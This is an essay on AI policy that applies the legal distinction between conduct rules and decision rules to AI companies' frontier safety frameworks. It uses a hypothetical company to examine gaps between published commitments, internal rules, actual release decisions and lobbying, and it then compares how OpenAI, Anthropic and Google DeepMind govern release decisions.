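# Conduct Rules and Decision Rules in AI Companies' Safety Policies

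## What are conduct rules and decision rules, and what is an AI safety framework?

A conduct rule is addressed to the general public and guides how people behave. A decision rule is addressed to officials, or anyone else who decides cases, and guides their decisions. The ban on theft is the standard example. Citizens learn from it that they must not steal, but a judge needs a further rule to decide what to do with a convicted thief. Legal theorists distinguish the two kinds of rule because their content can differ; for example, a state can forbid something to everyone and still want its judges to let some offenders go.

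An AI safety framework is a document in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nine other developers had published one by the end of 2025. The people inside a company who decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level and whether it can be released may rely on more than the public text, including unpublished policies, instructions and settled ways of reading a phrase. The companies also address lawmakers, who draft the rules that will bind them. A company can therefore give different rules to different audiences, much as a legal system can. Nobody appears to have applied the legal distinction to AI companies in print before, and it is an open question how well it fits.

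### Two laws against theft

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham stated the distinction in 1789. He treated the command "Let no man steal" and an order telling judges to have convicted thieves hanged as separate laws, because they command different acts and address different people. But he also thought that the order to the judge contains the order to the public, since a man who learns that judges hang thieves also learns, in the form most likely to impress him, that he must not steal. On this view, a lawmaker could usually omit the bare prohibition without losing anything.

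*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984, *Harvard Law Review*) keeps Bentham's distinction but rejects the idea that a decision rule always implies its conduct rule. If it did, one set of rules would serve both audiences, and the distinction would matter little. Legal philosophers had reached that conclusion from two opposite directions, and Dan-Cohen argues against both.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen reduced all law to directives to officials. *General Theory of Law and State* (Kelsen, 1961, first published in 1945) defines law as a technique of organised coercion. In Kelsen's account, morality goes no further than "thou shalt not kill", whereas the law forbids murder by providing that a designated person shall apply coercion to the murderer. In the pair "one shall not steal; if somebody steals, he shall be punished", only the second half is therefore a genuine legal norm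 (a norm is a rule about what someone ought to do), and a precise account of the law could omit the first.

Dan-Cohen's answer comes from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who pointed out that Kelsen's account gives no way to distinguish a fine from a tax. Suppose one person pays a hundred pounds for parking across a fire exit and another pays a hundred pounds for a licence to sell fish. In both cases, the official's instruction is to collect the money if someone has done a certain thing. The first payment is a fine because the driver broke a rule meant to guide ordinary people, and an account of law that lists only instructions to officials leaves out that rule.

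Kelsen set out to refute the sociologist of law Eugen Ehrlich, who had written that the rule people live by and the rule by which judges decide "may be two quite distinct things". Ehrlich observed that a traveller back from abroad can describe how people there marry and make contracts, but will have little to report about how their courts settle lawsuits. Kelsen quoted him at length and replied that without coercion in the definition of law, nothing separates law from any other ordering of society. That reply concerns what should be called law, and doesn't answer Ehrlich's observation that the two rules can differ.

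The opposite reduction, which Dan-Cohen attributes to the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, starts from conduct rules and treats courts as merely enforcing them. The objection is that conduct rules cannot guide a judge in her work as a judge. Every norm has a subject, the person it addresses, and an act, what that person is to do or avoid. The rule against theft has everyone as its subject and stealing as its act. A judge who passes sentence is neither stealing nor refraining from stealing, so she must be following another norm, whose subject is the judge and whose act is punishing. Ordinarily, that norm's conditions are that a conduct rule against stealing exists and that the defendant broke it.

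That second norm could have had different conditions. Lawmakers could direct judges to punish every breach, or every breach except those of a certain kind. According to Dan-Cohen, whether the decision rule should match the conduct rule is a question of policy and values, which logic cannot settle.

### The two sealed rooms

In a thought experiment, Dan-Cohen divides a society into the general public, whose members do things, and officials, who make decisions about members of the public. Each group is in its own soundproof chamber, a condition he calls acoustic separation. Lawmakers must therefore send two sets of messages. They send the public guidance on behaviour, based on what behaviour they want, and send officials guidance on decisions, based on what decisions they want. The two sets could be identical, but lawmakers would still have to send both.

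Then remove the walls. Three things change.

- A single sentence can now serve both audiences. A criminal statute warns the public off an act and at the same time gives judges the penalty. Its wording does not reveal which kind of rule it is, so Dan-Cohen classifies a rule by putting it back into the imaginary world and asking into which chamber lawmakers with this system's policies would have sent it.
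- Each group overhears what was meant for the other. People who know how judges decide may take that into account when they act, and judges who know what the public has heard may take that into account when they decide. Dan-Cohen calls these side effects.
- A side effect can work against the rule intended for that audience, and then the two rules conflict. In the sealed chambers they could not.

Even in the thought experiment, the separation might be incomplete. In a footnote, Dan-Cohen concedes that the public would presumably see who goes to prison, and could "guess decision rules from patterns of outcomes". Officials are also members of the public when off duty, and people take up and resign official posts. He wonders, not very seriously, about completing the separation with a device at the door of each chamber that induces temporary amnesia.

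### The example of duress

Duress is a defence for someone who commits a crime because another person threatened them, such as a driver forced at gunpoint to take bank robbers away from the scene. Lawyers have disagreed about whether courts should accept it. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought the law should be clearest and most emphatic when temptation is strongest. Defenders of the excuse reply that it is unfair to punish someone for giving in to pressure that her judges might not have resisted either. A legal system with a single rule for everyone has to give up some deterrence or some fairness.

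With the two chambers, the law does not have to give up either. The public hears the prohibitions but nothing about duress, so the law gives the threatened driver every reason it can to resist. Officials hear that they should not punish a person who acted under such a threat. Duress is therefore only a decision rule, and the old dilemma was a conflict between the ban on robbery and the side effect of a rule meant for judges.

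That side effect takes at least two forms. Some people who know of the defence will give in to a threat they would otherwise have withstood, and others will pretend they were threatened. On the first, Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, a reply to Dan-Cohen, quotes Dan-Cohen's fear that public knowledge of the defence "might move people to succumb to threats" when society needs them to hold out.

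Dan-Cohen does not think the two rules should usually differ, because people plan their affairs around what they expect courts to do, and fairness normally requires courts to meet those expectations. Duress is an exception because its decision rule is more lenient than its conduct rule, and a defendant who expected punishment has no complaint when a court excuses him. This reasoning depends on who is harmed by leniency, so a case in which someone else had relied on the stricter rule would need a new argument.

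### Partial separation, and strategies without a strategist

Dan-Cohen argues that real societies have partial acoustic separation, even though they have no soundproof chambers. Once officials form a distinct group, some messages are more likely to register with them than with everyone else. He expects the degree of separation to vary between societies, and within a society between groups and issues. Where it exists, a legal system can send different rules to different audiences, which is called selective transmission.

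Singer describes some of the techniques. A legislature can write a vague statute so that cautious people stay well away from the forbidden act, while courts read the statute narrowly and acquit those who only came near it. It can also use ordinary words that judges will take in a technical sense. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Conduct Rules and Decision Rules* (2003), a short introduction for law students, gives an example. A court announces that ignorance of the law is no excuse, which everybody understands. In the same opinion, it lets an ignorant defendant go because the mental state required for the crime included knowing the legal status of the act. Hardly anyone outside the legal profession follows that reasoning.

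The separation can also be between two groups of decision-makers, rather than between the public and officials. Dan-Cohen mentions the practice of not telling jurors, who decide cases, that they have the power to acquit in defiance of an unjust law.

When Dan-Cohen writes of "strategies," he includes strategies without a strategist, an idea he borrows from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. These are patterns that look like tactics serving some interest, although nobody may have designed them. For example, a judge who writes for other lawyers because that is her job produces text that the public will not read. This separates what the public hears from what lawyers hear, even if she never thought about it. So a difference between what two audiences hear does not prove that anyone set out to deceive either of them.

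Dan-Cohen thought the distinction generally valid, but he confined his argument and examples to criminal law and said that any use in other fields would be an incidental benefit. He offered an interpretation, to be judged by whether it makes sense of enough puzzling cases, and did not offer a causal theory of how selective transmission arises. He also declined to endorse selective transmission. He wrote that pointing it out may serve as a warning as much as an approval, and he left the question of its legitimacy to the end of his article.

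Singer was not persuaded by Dan-Cohen's disclaimers and read him as a supporter of the practice. He also denied that Anglo-American criminal law works this way. One of his objections concerns published opinions, such as the 1964 decision in which the Supreme Court of California accepted a reasonable mistake about a girl's age as a defence to statutory rape. If such an opinion becomes a conduct rule because people can now read it, then every court that announces a decision rule ends the separation by announcing it. If it stays a decision rule because only lawyers read law reports, then its status depends on who actually reads it. The second answer seems closer to Dan-Cohen's meaning, and it makes separation a matter of evidence about audiences. The dispute continued after both articles. Robinson, Garvey and Ferzan (2011) opened their collection *Criminal Law Conversations* with Dan-Cohen's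 piece and included replies such as Kyron Huigens's "Duress Is Never a Conduct Rule".

Outside criminal law, the model therefore provides a useful vocabulary but very little proof. The analysis implies that an AI company's two sets of rules could differ, but we can only establish whether they do from the company's documents and decisions.

### Where safety frameworks came from

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes safety frameworks as documents on how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models before and during deployment. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.

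METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks and to state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme case, according to a UK Government press release, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds.

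By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Publishing a framework began as a voluntary practice but is now partly a legal duty, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the EU's AI Act imposes its own safety duties.

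### What a framework contains

METR compared the twelve frameworks and found nine recurring parts. No part beyond safeguards on deployment, accountability and updating appears in all of them.

| Part | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with this part (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To describe levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | To protect the trained model itself from theft | 11 |
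| Deployment safeguards | To limit access to dangerous abilities and prevent their misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | To stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in ways that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | To test at set points before, during or after release | 9 |
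| Accountability | To set up internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | To revise the policy, by a stated procedure | 12 |

Naver and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments, which include language about not developing a model at all. Yet METR found no condition for halting development in either company's framework, though both frameworks have conditions for halting deployment.

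Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which a company commits to applying certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher level, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards even during the model's development.

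In practice, the company runs its tests, and people judge whether the results amount to High and whether the safeguards are good enough. The results can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI's sentence about High models is, in Dan-Cohen's terms, a packaged rule. Outsiders learn from it what to expect the company to release, and employees take it as an instruction. But the sentence doesn't quantify "meaningful" or "sufficiently", so whoever applies it needs something more, such as a passing score on a test or the way colleagues settled the last case. Outsiders may never see that further material. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal, proprietary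 tests, so third parties can hardly verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is an ordinary form of partial acoustic separation, and it can arise without anyone planning it.

Companies also define their thresholds differently. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm the company expects from a model, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could count as High at OpenAI while staying below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic at first set no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy: "Instead of prespecifying particular thresholds and safeguards today", Anthropic would keep assessing the risks and set the thresholds in a later version. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category without having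 set them, though the company continued to test for cyber abilities.

A reader of a framework also has to know which version is in force. METR's index of frameworks, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher.

The frameworks' effect on risk is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation or nuclear power. Few outsiders have checked whether companies comply, partly because most frameworks are new, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. A study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments found that the companies had kept some better than others.

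## Who are the public and the officials in an AI company, and when may their rules differ?

In criminal law it is easy to say who belongs in each of Dan-Cohen's two rooms. The public has to obey the rules, and officials decide what happens to people who don't. This is harder to say for a safety framework, because the company that publishes the rule also has to follow it. Only OpenAI, for example, can keep or break its commitment about deploying High models.

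Outsiders can rely on the rule, however. A hospital may buy access to a model, an engineer may take a job, and a legislator may decide that a bill can wait, all partly because they take the company's published rule as a promise to hold back dangerous models. Calling it a conduct rule therefore stretches Dan-Cohen's term, because the rule guides the conduct of the company's own people and also gives everyone else a reason to trust them.

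### Three audiences

An AI company has at least two groups with different jobs. Some staff build the models, run the tests and design the safeguards. Executives and boards decide whether a model has reached a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to release it. Both groups can read the published framework, but the staff also have test protocols and remember how the last case went, while the executives know the launch schedule and the likely consequences of a delay. Executives can often amend the framework too. The third audience is people outside the company, including the many who will never read the framework but would suffer if it failed.

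Police procedure is a closer parallel to this arrangement than the law of theft. Constitutional rules on searches and interrogations are a sort of criminal law for the police, since they forbid officers to do certain things to suspects. On that basis Steiker (1996), in *Counter-Revolution in Constitutional Criminal Procedure?*, adapted Dan-Cohen's terms. Her conduct rules tell officers which methods the US Constitution forbids, and her decision rules tell courts what to do when an officer has used one.

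Steiker was trying to explain a disagreement among scholars. The US Supreme Court of the 1960s, under Chief Justice Earl Warren, had greatly expanded the rights of suspects, and many people expected the more conservative Court that followed to take those rights away. Almost thirty years later, some scholars thought it had, and others thought the rights were largely intact. In a short essay of the same title (1997), Steiker argues that both camps were right. The later Court kept most of the rules for the police but changed the consequences of breaking them. It added many of what she calls inclusionary rules, which let prosecutors use evidence that the police obtained unconstitutionally, or let a conviction based on such evidence stand.

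Her example is Robert Williams, who was charged with abducting and murdering a ten-year-old girl. He already had a lawyer when the police drove him between jurisdictions. During the drive, a detective who knew that Williams was deeply religious remarked that snow might hide the body and deny the girl a Christian burial, and Williams led the officers to it. In 1977 the Court barred the prosecution from using what Williams had said. In 1984, after a second trial, it allowed the evidence about the body because the police would very likely have found it without the detective's remark. The detective had still broken the rule, but the breach now did much less damage to the prosecution's case.

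Police officers learn the inclusionary rules in training and on the job. The public learns about police powers mostly from the media, and hears far more about suspects' rights than about what courts do when officers violate them. Steiker warns that sophisticated officers may break a rule when they know no court will respond. She also warns that the public is "bluffed", a word she takes from Dan-Cohen. People overestimate how tightly the courts constrain the police, so they give the police more trust and money than they otherwise might. She offers this second effect as one factor among many, and her short essay cites no survey of what the public believes.

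| | Theft | Police procedure | A safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to keep the rule | Everyone | Police officers | The company, through its staff and executives |
| Who decides what follows from a breach | Judges | Judges | The company's executives and board |
| Whom the rule protects | Owners of property | Suspects | People outside the company |
| Who usually hears only the published rule | Most of the public | Most of the public | Outside readers |

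Outsiders are worse off in the company's case than in Steiker's for two reasons. First, judges do not work for the police, whereas executives who excuse a breach of the framework are excusing their own company. Second, judges publish their opinions, so a patient journalist can find every inclusionary rule, but a company can keep its internal rules secret.

Steiker's sophisticated officer resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a man who wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him. Plaxton, in *The Challenge of the Bad Man* (2012), argues that some problems in criminal law become visible only from this man's point of view, because it shifts our attention from the legislature to the discretion of police officers and prosecutors. Similarly, a manager under pressure to release a model will want to know what the board did the last time a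 test came back late, and she won't find that in the framework.

### Three kinds of gap

The rules can come apart in three ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of another. Imagine a company called Larkfield.

A text gap is a difference between the published rule and the internal rule. For example, Larkfield promises in its framework that outside experts will test the safeguards on any model that reaches its biology threshold, and that it will not release the model before they finish. But the release team has an internal instruction that allows colleagues from another department to do the testing if no outside expert is free within a week.

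A practice gap is a difference between a company's rule, published or internal, and what the company decides or does. Suppose the instruction doesn't exist and every document at Larkfield requires outside experts. A rival announces a launch for Thursday, and Larkfield's executives release their own model on Wednesday with the outside tests half finished.

A lobbying gap is a difference between what a company publicly commits to or recommends and what it asks lawmakers for. For example, Larkfield's chief executive tells a conference that every developer should submit to outside testing. That same month, the company's lobbyist asks a state senator to remove the outside-testing clause from a bill.

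Only the text gap closely matches Dan-Cohen's model, with one rule for the people who watch and another for the people who decide. A practice gap may be a breach with no second rule behind it. But if Larkfield's executives cut the tests short four times in a row, their staff will reasonably conclude that the real rule is to test until a rival announces. An outsider who can see only the releases will have trouble telling a habit of breaking the rule from a settled exception to it. The lobbying gap involves two outside audiences, voters and lawmakers, and it can have an innocent explanation. Larkfield's executives might want outside testing but think the senator's clause would require the wrong kind. Anyone who alleges a lobbying gap has to compare the promise with the wording of the bill.

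A company's public and internal rules differ when some model would pass under one and fail under the other. An internal rule can add detail without creating such a difference. For example, a pass mark that makes OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" specific enough to apply does not contradict the public rule.

Vague public wording makes this hard to judge. A vague criminal statute can make the public more cautious, but vagueness in a safety framework tends to favour the company. Outsiders may take "outside experts" to mean people with no stake in the result, while the release team counts a contractor whose next job depends on Larkfield. A lawyer could say the words cover both. It is better to compare the internal rule with what a careful outside reader would think the company has promised, since that reader relies on the published words.

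### Who complains about leniency?

In the duress example, Dan-Cohen, who had defendants in mind, thought fairness did not require the two rules to match, because "no one is likely to complain" about escaping an expected punishment.

Singer answered that "the most obvious complainant will be the victim". He conceded that a robbery victim has not exactly relied on the rule against robbery, but said she will be annoyed, or worse, when she learns that breaking it carries a smaller penalty than she had been led to believe. His second complainant is someone who refrained from an act because the public rule seemed to forbid it, and who later learns that officials would not have punished it.

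Both complaints are stronger against an AI company. The company published its rule partly so that people would rely on it, so the weakness that Singer conceded is absent here. If Larkfield's executives excuse the company from outside testing, the company benefits, and the people who believed its promise bear the added risk. A legislator who let a testing bill die because developers had already promised to test cannot easily revive it. Singer's second complainant might be a rival that delayed its own model for two months because it thought that everyone was waiting for outside experts. The argument that made duress look harmless depends on who benefits from leniency and who bears the added risk, so it does not apply to this case.

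Singer also noticed an exception, which is that a victim who agrees with the reason for leniency may have no complaint. For example, someone robbed by a man who was himself being held at gunpoint may well want the court to acquit him. Suppose that Larkfield requires a two-day review of every change to its safeguards, and its engineers find a gap that users are exploiting to extract dangerous instructions. If the engineers close the gap at once and hold the review afterwards, they break the published rule in a way that the people it protects would have wanted.

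Hardly anyone probably reads safety frameworks or relies on their text, but people can still rely on a general belief about what AI companies do. Steiker's public had not read the Supreme Court's opinions, yet it formed a general belief about what the police could do. In the same way, people can rely on the belief that AI companies test for bioweapons before they release a model, without knowing which document contains the promise. This suggests that reliance is strong for a framework's headline commitments and weak for its details.

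The internal rule could instead be stricter than the public one. Larkfield might promise in its framework to add safeguards once a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while its internal rule requires them at a much lower level of help. Outsiders would then get more protection than the company promised, and it is hard to see what they could object to. Their only loss would be that they couldn't count on the extra protection, because Larkfield could drop the internal rule without telling anyone.

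But "stricter" is ambiguous, because a rule can be strict with one group at another's expense. The UK Supreme Court considered such a gap between published and internal rules in *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011). The British government's published policy was that foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences should normally be free while they awaited deportation. In April 2006 the public learned that prisons had released 1,013 such people before anyone considered deporting them. From then until September 2008, officials applied an unpublished policy that the home secretary described to the prime minister as a "near blanket ban" on release. A senior official testified that fifteen people were released between December 2006 and July 2008.

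To a nervous public, the secret rule was more protective, but it was much worse for the detainees, whose liberty the published presumption protected. The Court held the detention of the two men who appealed unlawful, although three of the nine judges dissented. The UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) reports that the men won only nominal damages, because the government could lawfully have detained them under the published policy too. So whether an internal rule is more or less protective than the published one has to be judged from the position of whoever the published rule protects. A company's stricter internal rule does no harm to people worried about catastrophe, but it may harm a customer who built a product on a published promise of access.

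### What a company may keep to itself

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from the public. A full description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Published test questions can end up in training data, after which a high score means little. A developer who knows the exact pass mark can tune a model to barely pass. A detailed account of how a safeguard works would also help competitors.

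Candour is another reason. Woods (2018) argues in *The Transparency Tax* that openness has drawbacks beyond a certain point. He quotes James Madison, who thought that the delegates who drafted the US Constitution could change their minds only because they met in private; if they had taken positions in public, they would have felt obliged to defend them. Woods adds that people can often agree on an outcome even when they could never agree on the reasons for it. Two members of Larkfield's safety committee might both vote to delay a model, one because she fears misuse and the other because he fears a lawsuit. If they had to publish a joint explanation, they might not reach a decision.

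But Woods separates four things that people group together as transparency: what a rule requires, why it exists, who knows about it and who is behind it. He finds that disclosing what a rule requires has few drawbacks, and that most of the drawbacks of transparency come from disclosing reasons and names. So although Woods sets out to defend secrecy, he offers little support to a company that hides what its rule requires. Larkfield can withhold the minutes of its safety committee and the questions in its biology test without having a second rule about who does the testing.

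Woods also describes how secrecy allows bad faith. A corporation that joins an environmental initiative as a silent partner can appease its critics for a while without changing anything, because nobody can check a private commitment. He suggests ways to keep the benefits of secrecy at lower risk, such as delayed disclosure and inspection by a trusted third party, though he warns that a weak inspector may create unjustified trust. He also cites the political theorist Dennis Thompson's view that acoustic separation is acceptable only if it improves the policy, citizens can evaluate that policy, and someone justifies it in public.

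### Rules that could not survive announcement

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), listed eight requirements that a government must meet to govern by law. Two of them are that it should publish its rules and that its officials should act in accordance with them. Fuller saw a kind of reciprocity in this, in which citizens keep the announced rules and the government judges them by those rules and no others. A company doesn't govern its readers, but it does ask for their trust. If it earns that trust with one rule and applies another, it breaks a similar bargain.

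English law makes a version of congruence a duty for public officials. In *Lumba*, government counsel accepted that an unpublished policy must not be inconsistent with a published one. Lord Dyson, in the UK Supreme Court, wrote that a decision-maker must follow the published policy, "and not some different unpublished policy", unless there are good reasons to depart from it. He based the duty on equal treatment and the avoidance of arbitrary decisions. The duty applies to ministers, and a private company doesn't come under it merely by publishing a framework. But the case shows that courts can compare a published policy with an unpublished one and act on the difference.

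Immanuel Kant proposed a more general test in 1795, under which actions that affect other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the test is hypothetical, since Kant wants us to consider what would happen if people published their maxims but doesn't require them to do so. It also points out that a maxim that fails the test is unjust, but one that passes may still be unjust for another reason.

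Kant's examples are plans that would fail if people heard of them. If a large state announced a policy of annexing its small neighbours, they would soon ally against it. Larkfield's text gap fails in the same way. Its maxim would be something like "promise outside testing, and skip it when the testers are slow". Larkfield made the promise to reassure people, but it would reassure nobody if Larkfield announced that maxim.

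Some plainly legitimate secrets seem to fail this test. The police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, since the mafiosi would stay away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deals with such cases by applying the test to the general policy instead of the particular secret. The police can announce that they carry out raids without warning, and the raids will still work. Similarly, the encyclopedia treats a government agency's refusal to confirm or deny that a document exists as defensible if the public has discussed the permitted grounds for secrecy and there are procedural checks on their use. Larkfield could state publicly that it keeps its test questions secret, explain why, and name the person outside the company who has seen them.

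This solution can be abused, because almost any rule passes the test if it is broad enough. A company could publish the rule "We depart from our framework when our judgement requires it" without defeating its purpose, but readers would learn very little about when to expect a departure. The test also constrains powerful actors less because, by Kant's reasoning, the stronger a ruler is, the more he can announce without frustrating his own plans. A company whose customers have nowhere else to go could announce a very loose rule and lose nothing.

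John Rawls asked more of moral rules than Kant did. He held that they must be suitable for being "widely known and explicitly recognized", so that people can teach them and use them to justify themselves to one another. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher, took the opposite view. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by their effects on everyone's happiness. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret.

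Sidgwick illustrates his reasoning by comparing celibacy with lying. He thought either would be a disaster if everyone practised it. Society can openly permit celibacy because the desire to marry will keep it rare. If society openly permitted lying, people would object to lies less and tell more of them. A useful lie must therefore remain an unacknowledged exception. The same reasoning gives Larkfield perhaps its best defence. Its executives are certain that one model is safe, although the outside experts haven't finished. If they announce an exception, every other developer will claim one too, so they release the model quietly and leave the public rule intact for everybody else.

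Philosophers still disagree about whether Sidgwick was right. Bernard Williams called his position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend it as something that follows from judging acts by their consequences (this is Peter Singer, not Dan-Cohen's critic Richard Singer). Brad Hooker, whose own theory they had criticised, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of the publicity requirement and argues that the usual defences of it fail.

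We can judge a company's case without settling this argument. Sidgwick's exception is for "an enlightened few" who can calculate the general good better than the public can. Executives deciding whether to release their own product have a financial interest in the answer, and if the exception stays secret, nobody can tell whether they acted for the general good or for profit. They have also invited people to rely on the rule, so a secret exception breaks a promise in addition to any other harm it does.

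Richard Singer's practical objections also apply. He thought that leaks were inevitable and that insiders would use their knowledge of the real rules to gain an unfair advantage. He also pointed out that some deciders would hear only the strict public rule and apply it, so similar cases would end differently. A new tester at Larkfield who has read the framework but not the internal instruction will hold one model for three weeks, while a colleague who knows the instruction passes a similar one in two days.

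Officials may also undermine the separation themselves. Singer recounts the English case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed a companion for food in 1884. The judges convicted them of murder and declared that necessity was no excuse. But they came into court without the black caps that English judges wore when passing a death sentence, and everyone understood that the Crown would spare the men, as it did. Singer explains that officials dislike announcing a harsh rule that they know nobody will enforce. Staff at an AI company who have to repeat a public promise they know to be hollow may feel much the same, and some of them will tell outsiders.

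### A test for an acceptable difference

Four questions sort most cases.

1. Direction: does the difference leave the people whom the published rule protects with more risk, or with less?
2. Materiality: could it change whether or when the company releases a model, or which safeguards the model has?
3. Reliance: have outsiders acted on the published rule, or given up some other protection because of it?
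4. Disclosure: has the company told them about the difference, specifically enough and early enough for them to respond?

A difference between the public rule and the officials' rule is unacceptable if it adds risk, could change a real decision and concerns something people rely on, unless the company discloses it. Larkfield's one-week instruction meets all three conditions. Its stricter internal threshold for biology is acceptable simply because it adds no risk. Its secret test questions don't amount to a second rule, and stating publicly that they are kept secret resolves most of the remaining concern. The hurried repair to the safeguards departed from the published rule but lowered the risk, and Larkfield should report it afterwards so that outsiders can check whether the emergency was real.

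The lobbying gap needs slightly different handling, because the published commitment may still be in force while the lobbyist works against a law that would make it binding. The people who rely on the commitment are voters and legislators who think the company supports such a law. They can answer Larkfield's objections to the senator's clause if the company publishes them in an open letter with reasons, but not if its lobbyist raises them in a private meeting.

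A company discloses little by warning only that it may depart from its framework. Readers need to know on what grounds it will depart, who decides, and whether they will hear about it. Even full disclosure only removes the difference between the two rules. If Larkfield adds the one-week exception to its published framework, it no longer misleads anyone, but it may still release its next model without an outside test.

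## What do the published frameworks tell the people who decide?

Real frameworks already contain exceptions like those Larkfield might add to its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each address two audiences in a single public document. In the opening pages, the company tells everyone how it will handle dangerous models. In later sections and appendices, it tells its decision-makers how to judge a case, whom to consult, and what to do if a rival has released something similar. Those later pages are public too, so any exceptions in them are disclosed. But few people who have heard of OpenAI's promise about High models will have read Appendix B, where OpenAI explains who makes the final decision on a release.

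All three documents are voluntary. Anthropic's is version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, from April 2026, and OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called version 2 "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, when it announced a separate document about its legal obligations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting version 2 by August because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. At the end of that month, it was still working on a framework for its training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

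### Who assesses, who decides and who can overrule

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff write reports and the Safety Advisory Group judges them | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | Not named |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | No separate body; staff comment on the draft | Not named |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
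| Who can overrule | The board | No stated power to reverse; the board and a trust must approve some reports | Not named |
| Standard | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Benefits justify the risks | The remaining risk is "acceptable" |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a new model and compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reads a report on the safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or improving them. The chief executive, or someone they designate, can accept or reject the recommendation.

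The group has little independence. The same leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decision when one is needed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This clause stops the group from blocking a launch by never reporting, but it also seems to let leadership approve a launch the group never reviewed. The board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees can demand information, so oversight of leadership depends heavily on how closely the directors examine its decisions.

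The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping any particular testing team either. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the people who decide work from a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The company adds a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release.

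This officer has several jobs that a legal system would usually separate. The officer approves releases, decides what the policy means where it is unclear, and proposes amendments together with the chief executive. The board must approve the amendments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, usually hear about a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it, but the Trust can require an outside review of a report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and can compare it with the public one.

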